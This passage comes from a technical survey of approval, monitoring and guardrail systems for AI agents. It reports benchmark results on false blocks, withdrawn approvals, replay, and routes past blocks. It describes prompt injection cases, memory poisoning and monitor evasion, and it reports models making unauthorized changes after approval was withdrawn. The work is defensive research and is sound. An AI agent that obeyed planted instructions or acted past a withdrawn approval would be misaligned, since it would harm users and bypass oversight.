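Santos-Grueiro requires "one complete justification", so every part of the evidence must belong to the same justification. Suppose Ben approves version 7 of the report, and the agent then revises it. He approves version 8 but withdraws that approval when he spots an error. A careless check might test separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version. It would pass because the approval of version 7 still stands and the withdrawn one names version 8, even though nobody currently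 approves sending version 8. If Ben's manager had separately approved version 8, that approval would be enough by itself.

Tying an approval to exact facts can create new false blocks. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, approvals for editing a support ticket covered only the ticket's current version. Someone then changed a field that the agent had not read, and the service refused 16 edits across five models. In another case, each model submitted two approved edits together. The first edit changed the ticket's version, which invalidated the approval for the second, so the service refused the second edit in all five runs.

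Tying each approval only to the facts that matter for the action reduces this problem. When any change on the service invalidated an approval, the service refused nine harmless cases. It allowed all nine when Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the relevant facts. For Ana's email, the approval should depend on the attachment's contents and Dana's address. An unrelated edit in the invoice folder shouldn't cancel it.

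### When someone withdraws an approval

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice a withdrawn approval and stop, using 18 tasks on simulated services. Each agent had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Each model had 36 runs with no signal, 36 with a notice and 36 with a tool for checking the status.

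Without a signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an unauthorized change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more, because GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the tool available, GPT-5.6 Sol had two unauthorized completions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 22.

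The results of the runs without a signal depend partly on luck, since in some of them no available tool could have revealed the change. They still show that the service has to do the checking, because an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and miss a withdrawal that comes just after it last checked.

In a separate test, three stronger models fixed software bugs and published the fixes. The owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live version. A service that checked only whether the code was in the expected state published all 12 unauthorized updates, and one that also checked the permission published none. The code passed its tests in every case, so a benchmark that tests only the code would have counted the unauthorized updates as successes.

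Checking gets harder when different services hold the approval and the resource. The mail service can't lock Ben's approval while it sends an email. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a short-lived grant for the exact action, which the mail service uses up as it sends. If Ben withdraws his approval after the grant goes out, the grant still works until it expires. For a grant with lifetime τ, and clocks that are each within ε of the correct time, the longest delay between issue and use is:

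```
τ + 2ε
```

Giving grants a shorter lifetime makes withdrawal take effect sooner but causes more blocks when the system is slow. On a desktop computer with sixteen workers sharing one client process, about 99% of independent actions finished when grants lasted one second, but almost none finished when they lasted a tenth of a second. After Santos-Grueiro moved the test to a cloud machine and gave each worker its own process, over 95% finished with tenth-of-a-second grants. The right lifetime therefore depends on the system's measured delays. If Ben needs to cancel instantly, the services have to coordinate each action or be able to revoke grants already issued.

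Microsoft has adopted a protocol for this gap in its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection of controls for AI agents. Its design decision ADR 0030, accepted in September 2026, calls for approvals that are bound to one action and fail closed. According to Santos-Grueiro, the protocol checks a one-time approval and uses it up in a single indivisible step. Earlier that year, Microsoft (2026) had described the toolkit's approval workflows as having "quorum logic", so an action can require agreement from several approvers. ADR 0030 governs what an approval can do once approvers have granted it.

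### Retries and replay

A permission that works once can still lead to two actions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The system issues a single-use token, which authorizes one call, and the transfer succeeds. But the agent never receives the acknowledgement, so it requests the transfer again. Because the user's confirmation is still valid, the system issues a new token, and the user pays twice even though each token worked only once.

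This can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of an action was uncertain. In 39.8% of them, the agents proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout. These figures apply to tasks that have already hit a problem, so the rate for ordinary tasks would be much lower.

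The remedy is to count uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the action, the user's confirmation, and a budget b for how many times the action may happen. A new request under the same confirmation returns the existing record and can't create a new budget.

Each permitted use goes through three states:

```
issued → prepared → committed
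```

When several workers try to use the same permission, only one can move it from "issued" to "prepared". The system does this before it contacts the outside service. If the connection then fails, a retry carries the same identifying key as the first attempt. A service that recognizes the key returns the earlier result without repeating the action. The numbers of permitted uses issued, admitted for execution and carried out then satisfy:

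```
carried out ≤ admitted ≤ issued ≤ b
```

The first inequality holds only if the outside service recognizes repeated keys. An ordinary mail server that ignores them could still send Ana's email twice after a crash. CapLease would have admitted the call only once, but it can't determine whether the first attempt reached the server.

Withdrawing an approval goes through the same record. If Ana withdraws hers before the "prepared" state, the call can't start. If she is too late, the system finishes the attempt already under way. When an agent delegates the action to another agent, the second agent's permission comes out of the first one's budget, so they can't both use the same permission.

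The record also has to match different forms of the same action, such as a payment with its arguments written another way. Xu and colleagues tested matching on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of calls with different effects. Normalization rules for each tool cut the share of equivalent pairs that were missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules didn't treat any calls with different effects as the same, an error that would have caused false blocks.

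In all 282 workflows of the main test, four published permission systems allowed a new permission for an action that was already complete. CapLease never allowed this, and neither did a version that kept everything on a central server, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the kind of token. It also depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled tools that change things as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 97% of 9,584 test cases.

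APPA instead stops a silent replay by requiring a new ruling for every dispatch. If the confirmation of Ana's email gets lost and the agent tries again, Ben has to rule again. He may well approve, not knowing that the first email arrived. CapLease has the same limitation if the retry triggers a new question instead of reusing Ben's first confirmation. The prompt should therefore include a warning that an earlier attempt may have succeeded.

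### When a manipulated agent asks for the exception

Binding an approval to an exact action ensures that the system does what Ben approved, but an attacker may still have helped choose what he was asked to approve.

Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification, a condition for this problem, in 2001. It requires, roughly, that an attacker not be able to influence what a system releases. An exception that sends restricted data to Dana counts as a release for this purpose, even if the data keeps its label.

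In the harmful invoice run, Ana answers the prompt herself, but a vendor's hidden instructions have led the agent to prepare raw rows and propose the email. The attacker has influenced which file she is asked to approve and when she is asked. If the agent also writes the explanation in the prompt, the attacker may have influenced that too. If Ana approves, she releases data she wouldn't have released without the attack, so her approval alone doesn't meet the condition.

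Ana's role is to catch such requests, but a technical guarantee can't depend on her always being right, especially if the attacker can keep trying until a request looks convincing. If she recognized and refused every harmful request, the attacker could influence the questions without influencing the releases. The condition would then hold, but only because of her judgment.

Corollary 7 is a partial substitute. The attacker can't obtain an exception outside the mandates, so a deceived person can release only what the mandates allow. The attacker still has some choice within them. For example, if Ben may approve any finance file for Dana, a manipulated agent can pick the most damaging one.

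Having another model decide doesn't remove the influence if that model reads the same material. AWS warns in its developer guidance that hostile content could lead a model to classify a risky request as low-risk. It recommends basing the classification mainly on fixed logic, to which a model can add an opinion for the fixed logic to check.

A design comes closer to robust declassification when the important choices come from trusted sources. Ana could specify the recipient and the type of report before the agent reads any supplier email, and an approved program could compute the totals. The program must also choose which rows to include, because a manipulated agent that could choose them could ask for the "total" of a single invoice, revealing that invoice's amount.

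When a person still has to decide, the monitor can at least build the approval prompt from facts it has checked. For the harmful run, it could show that the attachment contains individual invoices from restricted data and that the agent had also read an outside email. It would show the agent's own explanation separately, as an untrusted statement. The attacker would still have caused the request, but Ana would see evidence against approving it.

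### The overall pass rate for harmful calls

The effect of exceptions on safety depends on how often people approve harmful calls. Let m be the rule's miss rate, the share of harmful calls that it fails to block. Let a be the share of blocked harmful calls that people then allow. A harmful call can get through because the rule misses it, which happens with probability m. Otherwise, the rule blocks it, with probability 1 − m, and a person allows it with probability a. The overall pass rate is:

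```
m + (1 − m)a
```

If the system offers no exceptions, a = 0 and the pass rate is m. This rate doesn't count harm done outside the guardrail, for example when a frustrated user sends the file by hand.

The following table uses made-up values of m and a:

| Rule's miss rate (m) | No exceptions (a = 0) | People allow 10% | People allow 20% | People allow 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10.9% | 20.8% | 50.5% |
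| 5% | 5% | 14.5% | 24% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 60% |

Once a rule is fairly accurate, most of the remaining risk comes from exceptions. If a rule misses 5% of harmful calls and people allow 20% of those it blocks, 24% of harmful calls get through. Cutting the rule's misses to 1% reduces that total to 20.8%, while halving the share that people allow instead reduces it to 14.5%.

The formula assumes one decision per blocked call. If an agent can ask k times and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. With a at 10%, five requests give a 41% chance. Real decisions aren't independent. Someone who has understood and refused a request will probably refuse it again, while someone who is tired of prompts may give in. A limit on repeated requests protects against approvals given out of fatigue.

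The formula also assumes that each exception covers only one call. Session and standing permissions let some later harmful calls through with no further decision. If s is the share of harmful calls that existing permissions already cover, and m and a describe the remaining calls, the pass rate becomes:

```
s + (1 − s)(m + (1 − m)a)
```

With m at 5% and a at 20%, increasing s from zero to 10% raises it from 24% to 31.6%. A one-time exception keeps s at zero but leads to more prompts than a session permission, which could raise a if people stop reading them.

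Exceptions also let through harmless calls that the rule would otherwise block. Let f be the share of harmless calls that the rule blocks and h the share of those blocks that people lift. The share of harmless calls that stays blocked is then f(1 − h). Ideally, h is high and a, the share of correct blocks that people lift, is low.

In the invoice task, a prompt that shows only the command looks the same to Ana in both runs, so without other information she is equally likely to approve the harmless email and the harmful one. If she approves half of these prompts, half of the harmless emails that the rule blocked will be sent, and so will half of the harmful ones. Showing her whether the attachment holds totals or individual invoices lets her treat the two kinds of email differently.

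## Benchmark tests of how much harmless work is blocked

Researchers estimate a rule's miss rate m and false-block rate f using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct answers.

### Matched tasks and separate counts

The harmless tasks in a benchmark have to resemble the harmful ones. A rule that blocks every attachment to Dana would appear to block no harmless work if the harmless tasks only involved reading the audit timetable. The two invoice runs make a better test because they use the same tool, recipient and filename and differ only in what report.csv contains.

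The tasks in *AgentBoundary* (2026) come in families of four that share the same tools and workflow. One task in each family is plainly harmless and checks whether the agent can do the job at all. Another looks risky but includes what makes the action appropriate, such as a permission or an internal destination. The benchmark measures whether agents themselves refuse too much, but its design would also work for testing guardrails, since false blocks mostly affect harmless work that looks risky.

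A test should count false blocks, missed violations and finished tasks separately, because a guardrail can reduce violations just by keeping the agent from acting. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns written policies into rules on tool calls. One of its two checks for unnecessary blocking compares the system's refusals with those of a separate set of reference rules. The reference rules also refused all 228 calls that the system refused for an airline, and 153 of the 159 it refused for a shop. The other six would not have changed any data.

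The other check is to count the changes that the agent still makes. The shop's agent made as many as it did without the guardrail, but the airline's agent made a third as many. Blocking only the changes that broke the policy would have caused a similar drop, because they made up more than 60% of the airline agent's changes without the guardrail. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a lot of work was lost.

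A low false-block rate on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports tests of models that scan tool results for prompt injection. One model, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Those AgentDojo flags would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

### A monitor tested on matched tasks

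Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on pairs like the invoice task, drawn from email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. They used 12 pairs to develop it and a separate 24 to test it. In 16 of the 24 test pairs, a guardrail could recognize the harmful version only by looking at earlier steps.

Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ran both versions of each pair five times with the gate off and five times with it on, for a total of 960 runs. The gate blocked a call if the monitor reported a violation or returned "unknown". When the gate was off, the test approved every call. The runs were identical up to the first critical call, so any difference began there.

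| Model | Gate | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful runs with an unauthorized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 104 of 120 | 52 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 100 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 110 of 120 | 58 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 106 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

For each model, the gate prevented about 88% of the unauthorized effects and led to four fewer completed tasks out of 120. The models failed more harmless tasks than that on their own, 16 for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

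Tests on weak agents can understate how much useful work a guardrail prevents, because blocking a task that the agent would have failed anyway doesn't lower its completion rate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested one strict policy on five Qwen models of different sizes. The policy lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by 10 percentage points for the smallest model, which finished 20% without it, and by 57 points for the largest, which finished 75% without it. The small loss that Hossain and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to current agents, which finish far more of their tasks. However, a stronger agent might find an acceptable way to continue after a block, which would reduce the loss.

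Hossain and colleagues also ran a separate audit of the monitor's verdicts on 120 harmful and 120 harmless calls:

| Type of call | Violation | Unknown | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| Harmless | 5 | 2 | 113 |

If "unknown" counts as a block, the gate would stop 113 of the 120 harmful calls and 7 of the 120 harmless ones. The calls are five scripted variants of each of the 24 held-back pairs, and Hossain and colleagues warn against treating them as 240 independent cases. The error rates are therefore less certain than they would be with 240 unrelated calls.

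The monitor's accuracy depended heavily on checking against the user's own restriction, such as Ana's instruction to send only summary totals. When Hossain and colleagues removed that check and left only generic warnings about sensitive actions, false alerts rose from 5 to 15 of 120, and the monitor caught 30 instead of 69 of the 80 violations that depend on earlier steps. In the invoice task, a monitor with only generic warnings could treat any email of financial data to an outsider as suspect, whereas Ana's instruction lets it distinguish the totals from the rows.

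The main results also assume complete records. With partial records, harmless completion fell to 76.7%. False alerts rose only slightly, to 8 of 120, so most of the drop came from blocking "unknown" verdicts. Companies whose tools keep separate or partial logs will probably see completion rates closer to 76.7%.

A fixed set of attacks adapted to the monitor reduced the number of violations it caught from 69 to 60 out of 80. False alerts stayed at 5 out of 120, so a company that tracked only false alerts would not notice the drop in detection.

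### Broad and narrow conditions

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares guardrails on actions whose circumstances change between planning and execution. In one example, an agent plans to promote a snapshot of company data that has passed validation. Before the agent acts, either someone updates an audit field, which is harmless, or the validation fails, which makes the promotion unsafe. Either event changes the snapshot's version number.

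One benchmark test compared three guards on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, using scripted actions and changes. The broadest guard blocks the action after any change in the system. Another blocks it only if the record the agent read has a new version number. The narrowest rechecks the conditions that make the action safe, such as the validation result.

| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes under the listed conditions |
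|---|---|---|
| Anything has changed | 100% | 0 |
| The record has a new version | 80% | 0 |
| A safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0 |

The extra blocks from the two broader guards added no safety on the conditions that Zheng and colleagues had listed in advance. The researchers then added five hazards that the narrow guard's conditions didn't cover, and it failed to block any of them. A narrow rule can eliminate false blocks on known cases, but someone has to list the conditions that matter and keep the list up to date.

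The same guardrail can also block very little harmless work or nearly all of it, depending on the permissions it enforces. Sankar and colleagues built LEANGUARD, which checks each call against formal rules and the record of the task. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with rules based on each company's written policy. When agents received the reason for each block, task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

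Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in fields such as travel, finance and medicine. In this test, agents were allowed to read data but not to change anything. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed at about 75% in telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required a change, and fell to zero in travel, finance and legal work. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but they acknowledge that a policy that permits harmless changes would protect less.

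Agents finished 1,918 harmless tasks without LEANGUARD but failed them with it. In half of these tasks, the agent needed to register a medical patient and LEANGUARD refused. Most of the others needed a booking, a trade, an email or some other change that nobody had authorized. Only 103 tasks were first blocked because LEANGUARD couldn't evaluate the call. Most of the blocks overall were correct under the read-only policy and false only from the user's point of view, so better tracking would not have removed them.

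LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, and 14% of those blocks had no basis in the written policies. Of the calls blocked without basis, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the policies. A software fault in the handling of prices caused the other 72 blocks.

### Stricter policies

In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured the effects of making one guardrail stricter. Without using a language model, they replayed recorded sequences of tool calls in which they had made 20% of the eligible calls unsafe, for example by pointing a deletion at a file outside the project. Some runs also included faults such as timeouts. They tested five policies, each adding controls to the one before, with 45 runs per policy.

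| Controls in the policy | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Valid argument types | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus limits on arguments, calls and cost | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Plus approvals for risky calls and removal of secrets from results | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

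The first two controls made no difference to safety or task completion in this test. The limits on arguments, calls and cost blocked most unsafe calls, but task completion fell by more than half.

That fall in completion doesn't measure how much harmless work was lost. False blocks add up over a sequence, but the test also put unsafe calls into the tasks, and a recorded script can't replace a blocked deletion with a safe one, as an agent might. The stricter policies also limit retries, so some tasks may have failed because the guardrail stopped a retry that would have got past a timeout. Completion on the unaltered tasks would be a better measure.

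The results in the last row are uncertain because each policy had only 45 runs. The drop from 13.3% to 6.7% means that three tasks succeeded instead of six, and neither this drop nor the rise in blocked unsafe calls was statistically significant. The approvals were simulated, so the test did not measure how real people would answer. Sigdel and Baral recommend adding the limits first and reserving approvals for high-risk operations.

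### Logic rules, risk scores and models

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying the same policy: logic rules, a hand-written program based largely on risk scores, and a language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three received the same facts about each tool, such as which data it reads and whether it contacts outside servers.

In one test, the three evaluators decided whether to admit each of eight harmless and eight malicious tools before any agent used it. The malicious tools kept the normal functions of real tools but had hidden harmful behaviour. Using facts from descriptions, system activity and trial runs, each evaluator rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones.

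Adding an analysis of the source code led to more false rejections. The logic rules and the model each rejected seven of the eight malicious tools but also two harmless ones. The scoring program rejected all eight malicious tools and five harmless ones. The logic rules and the model both rejected a harmless terminal controller because its code could run programs and capture the screen. Administrators need these functions, but attackers also use them. With the source code analysis, none of the evaluators admitted any harmless tool without restrictions, a drawback that the rejection counts don't include.

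In the other test, all three evaluators correctly judged all 20 scripted scenarios, in which an agent used one or more tools for a task. However, Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the rules work as intended. The reported scores also imply that only six of the scenarios were harmless, too few to estimate a false-block rate.

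They also tested versions with parts of the policy removed. Without its explicit rules for these decisions, the model blocked four of the six harmless scenarios and missed one of the 14 harmful ones. Without rules about combinations of actions, the scoring program blocked no harmless scenarios but missed four harmful ones. A simpler version that also lacked some built-in exceptions, such as those for certain classes of command, blocked two harmless scenarios and missed six harmful ones.

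These exceptions are conditions written into the policy, unlike permissions that a user grants at a prompt. Ravindran and Deochake warn that logic rules give consistent but not necessarily correct answers, and that a single missing exception can cause a wrong decision.

A model's accuracy can change sharply with the kind of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports results for Llama-Guard-3-8B, an older model built to classify unsafe content. On one test set, it missed 15% of violations and falsely blocked 9% of harmless cases. On prompt injections from AgentDojo, it missed 46% and falsely blocked 10% of harmless cases. Measuring only false blocks would have shown almost no difference between the two sets.

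### When harmful calls are rare

The audit by Hossain and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless calls, and 113 of the gate's 120 blocks (94%) were correct. Harmful calls are much rarer in ordinary work, so a much larger share of the blocks there will be false.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Let p be the share of calls that are harmful and d the share of harmful calls that the gate blocks (1 − m). With f again as the false-block rate, the probability that a blocked call is harmful is:

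```
p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)
```

In the audit, the gate blocked 113 of 120 harmful calls (d = 94.2%) and 7 of 120 harmless ones (f = 5.8%). At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 calls were harmful, the gate would block about 9 of them and about 583 of the 9,990 harmless calls, so fewer than 2% of the blocked calls would be harmful.

| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
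|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as in the audit | 4,708 | 292 | 94% |
| 200 | 188 | 572 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 583 | 1.6% |

Catching more harmful calls barely changes the last row. Even if the gate caught all 10, fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the gate would have to block only about one harmless call in 1,000, instead of one in 17.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a network with two break-ins a day among 100,000 events. If a detector caught 70% of break-ins and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, about 42% of its alarms would still be false. He cites research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

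The figure of 583 is probably too high for everyday work, because the harmless calls in the audit were chosen to resemble attacks. Most of an agent's calls are simpler ones, such as opening a file, which a gate would rarely block. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 10,000 calls resemble those in the audit, that these include all 10 harmful ones, and that the gate never blocks the rest. The gate would then make about 58 false blocks, and 14% of its blocks would be correct.

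The share of harmful calls is also an assumption. On τ²-bench, where nobody was attacking the agents, Sankar and colleagues found that agents without a guardrail made changes the rules forbid in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). This is a rate per task for fairly small models, and they call it a lower bound because their check couldn't tell whether customers had consented. If 2% of the checked calls were harmful, as in the middle row of the table, three out of four blocks would still be false.

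These proportions affect how people learn to answer the prompts. In the case with 10 harmful calls in 10,000, someone who allowed every blocked call without reading it would be right more than 98% of the time, but would let through all nine harmful calls the gate had caught.

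## Benchmark tests of ways to continue after a block

After a guardrail blocks a call, the agent may still be able to finish the task within the rules and without a prompt if the guardrail reports what is missing or provides a safer way to handle the data. Several groups have built guardrails that do this and tested how much work the agents then finish.

### Four routes past a block

When APPA blocks a call, the refusal lists the ways to continue that the company's policy allows. The agent, or a person with the authority, can choose one or drop the call. Kravchenko and colleagues identify four such ways and wrote Bench-Corp, a benchmark of 20 office tasks, to test them.

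| Route | What happens | Bench-Corp example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a missing step | The agent makes the earlier call that the rule requires | Log a legal clearance before emailing contract terms to a client |
| Obtain a ruling | An authority permits this one call | Get outside approval before recording a wire transfer |
| Transform the data | A trusted program produces a version that may be released | Email the name of an employee's onboarding buddy without the rest of the HR file |
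| Use a branch | A disposable copy of the agent reads the data | Reply to a public forum thread, then file an internal ticket |

An agent can complete a missing step without the permission it would need for a ruling, which is APPA's one-time exception. The contract task is easier than most real requests because the user tells the agent in the prompt to log the clearance if policy requires it.

For a transformation, the company registers a program and states which data the program may take in and what label its output gets. In the invoice task, the program could add up the rows as the agent fetches them. The model would then receive only the totals, and the session's label would still include Dana as a reader. APPA does not check whether the output label is correct, so a program that let individual invoices through would leak them.

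A branch is useful when the agent needs a few facts from a source that would tighten its label. APPA stops a call of this kind until the agent either accepts the tighter label or moves the reading into a branch. A branch that returns only fixed fields works like this:

1. The agent writes a form with the fields it needs. A field can hold a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a fixed list, but not free text.
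2. APPA starts the branch with a copy of the conversation so far and the session's current label.
3. The branch reads the data. Its own label tightens, while the main session's label stays the same.
4. APPA checks that the completed form has the right shape, passes the values back and discards the rest of the branch's conversation.

The branch has to start with the session's current label. If it started with a clean one, an agent that had already read the invoice rows could open a branch and email them from there. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions. Any email it sent has already gone out, and the shared log still records it.

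The form limits how much text the branch can return, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are true. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead the branch to report a critical fault as minor. The company has to decide in advance whether to trust completed forms. Unless it decides to trust them, the returned values keep the branch's stricter label and make the main session's label stricter.

Clearing some blocks takes several steps, such as supplying a missing ticket and getting a ruling on the recipient. APPA searches the possible combinations of steps, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the search finds one that clears the block whenever the registered tools, programs and authorities provide one.

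### A support ticket and a refund

Kravchenko and colleagues use the example of a support agent to show how the routes combine. The agent reads a public issue tracker, updates internal databases and later refunds a customer. If it opened the tracker page directly, its session would become suspicious, and APPA would block every later internal update.

The agent instead opens a branch with a form for a ticket number, a severity and a component, the last two each chosen from its own fixed list. The branch reads the page and fills in the form. APPA checks the form and returns the three values. The main session never contains the page's text, so it stays trusted and the agent can update the databases.

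Later the agent calls `refund_customer`, which requires a manager's approval. APPA blocks the call and reports that this approval is the only thing missing. The agent requests it, the manager approves this one refund, and the call goes through.

In this example, a person has to approve only the refund. Without the branch, they would also have had to approve each internal update. The agent can skip those approvals only because the company decided to trust the form. If the page's author tricked the branch into returning another customer's ticket number, the agent would update the wrong record without anyone's approval.

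### How much work APPA preserved

Kravchenko and colleagues ran Bench-Corp with three models, five times per task, under an ordinary prompt and under one that encouraged agents to take shortcuts and obey instructions found in documents. Agents guarded by APPA completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt. No attack succeeded in the 600 guarded runs.

| Model | Completed with APPA | Completed unguarded | Attacks that succeeded unguarded |
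|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 90.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 90% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 92.5% | 30% |

The guardrail cost at most 2.5 percentage points of task completion, and the unguarded runs show that the attacks worked when nothing stopped them.

In a further test with GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers removed one part of APPA at a time. Completion fell from 88.0% to 35.0% when agents couldn't carry out the remedies that a refusal offers, and to 56.5% when they couldn't open branches. No attack succeeded in either version, so blocking alone was enough to stop the attacks, but much of the completed work depended on the remedies and branches.

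These drops are probably larger than an ordinary office would see, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the tasks together with the system, and each task needs at least one of the system's mechanisms. The 600 runs also repeat the same 20 tasks, so they cover far fewer than 600 situations. The paper's corresponding author lists an address at Archestra, a company that sells security software for AI agents, and no outside group helped produce the results.

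Results were less favourable on AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark of 24 tasks that other people wrote. APPA again stopped every attack, this time in 720 runs, but guarded agents completed 64% to 77% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt, while unguarded agents completed 83% to 98%.

Much of that loss came from tasks in which an attacker had planted false information in the agent's memory. Under the ordinary prompt, agents with APPA completed 71 of 150 runs of these tasks, while agents with a version of FIDES, the Microsoft system, completed all 150. But that version didn't check what passed from memory to the user, and it let 103 of 150 attacks succeed under the prompt that encouraged shortcuts. Part of APPA's shortfall also came from scoring, because in three of the memory tasks agents often gave a correct answer that lacked the exact phrase the benchmark required.

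### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES is designed to prevent the block. When a tool returns data that would tighten the session's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner (the model that chooses the next call) only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what it holds. For example, if Ana asks her agent to forward a supplier's email to Ben, the planner can do this without reading the email, so any hidden instructions in it never reach the planner.

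*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a task as data-independent when the same tool calls are right whatever the data contains. A request to complete today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the items before it can choose its calls.

FIDES has two ways to handle data-dependent tasks. The planner can ask a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, much like the form in an APPA branch. If that isn't enough, the planner can read the whole variable, but its session then takes on the stricter label and FIDES blocks more of its later calls.

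On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, FIDES stopped all the attacks. With the same rules in force, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an early reasoning model. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3%, and attacks got through. The protection therefore comes from the rules, and hiding the data reduces the false blocks they cause.

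AgentDojo is currently a weak test of this kind of design. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their evaluation partly because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the benchmark's hidden instructions in 160 unguarded runs. Their other reason, which matters more for false blocks, is that most AgentDojo tasks end soon after the agent reads the untrusted data, so a tightened label has few later steps to block.

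Two versions of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, where they completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. These figures are weak evidence of how FIDES performs in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues set up both versions themselves and gave them policies with no rules about exact recipients, required earlier steps, single releases or outside approval. Many Bench-Corp tasks depend on those rules.

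### Planning for fewer approvals

The planner in FIDES isn't shown the rules, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and run into blocks that a different plan would have avoided. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES by showing the planner the session's label and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

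Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, that is, to mark it as trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the session becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten calls. If the person endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten jobs after asking once. When no consequential call will follow, Prudentia can skip the question and accept the stricter label.

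Endorsing an email saves approvals but grants a wider permission. Someone who approves ten calls sees each action, while someone who endorses an email has to spot anything in it that could mislead the agent later. If they miss a hidden instruction, Prudentia treats the calls that follow from it as trusted, so endorsement has the same weakness as a session permission.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the equivalent for confidential data because whether a private document may be released depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia instead requests approval for the individual call.

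They measure the burden on people in two ways. One is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completed. The other is the completion rate when each task may use at most k approvals:

```
TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks
```

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes with no help. Kolluri and colleagues note that earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of guarded agents with the completion rate of unguarded agents, whose calls all run as if someone had approved them. That comparison overstates how much the guardrail would reduce task completion in a product that asks a person about risky calls anyway.

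On AgentDojo, an agent with even a basic label system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than one without labels, and it completed no fewer tasks. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and its TCR@0 was up to 9% higher. On WASP, a benchmark whose tasks are all data-independent, Prudentia needed no approvals. Each "up to" figure is the best result among several settings, so typical improvements are smaller.

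No people took part in these tests. To measure interruptions, the researchers counted the calls that broke a rule and assumed a person would approve each one. They left out failed tasks, in which agents often proposed one blocked call after another. A real user would see approval prompts for those calls too, so the count understates the interruptions.

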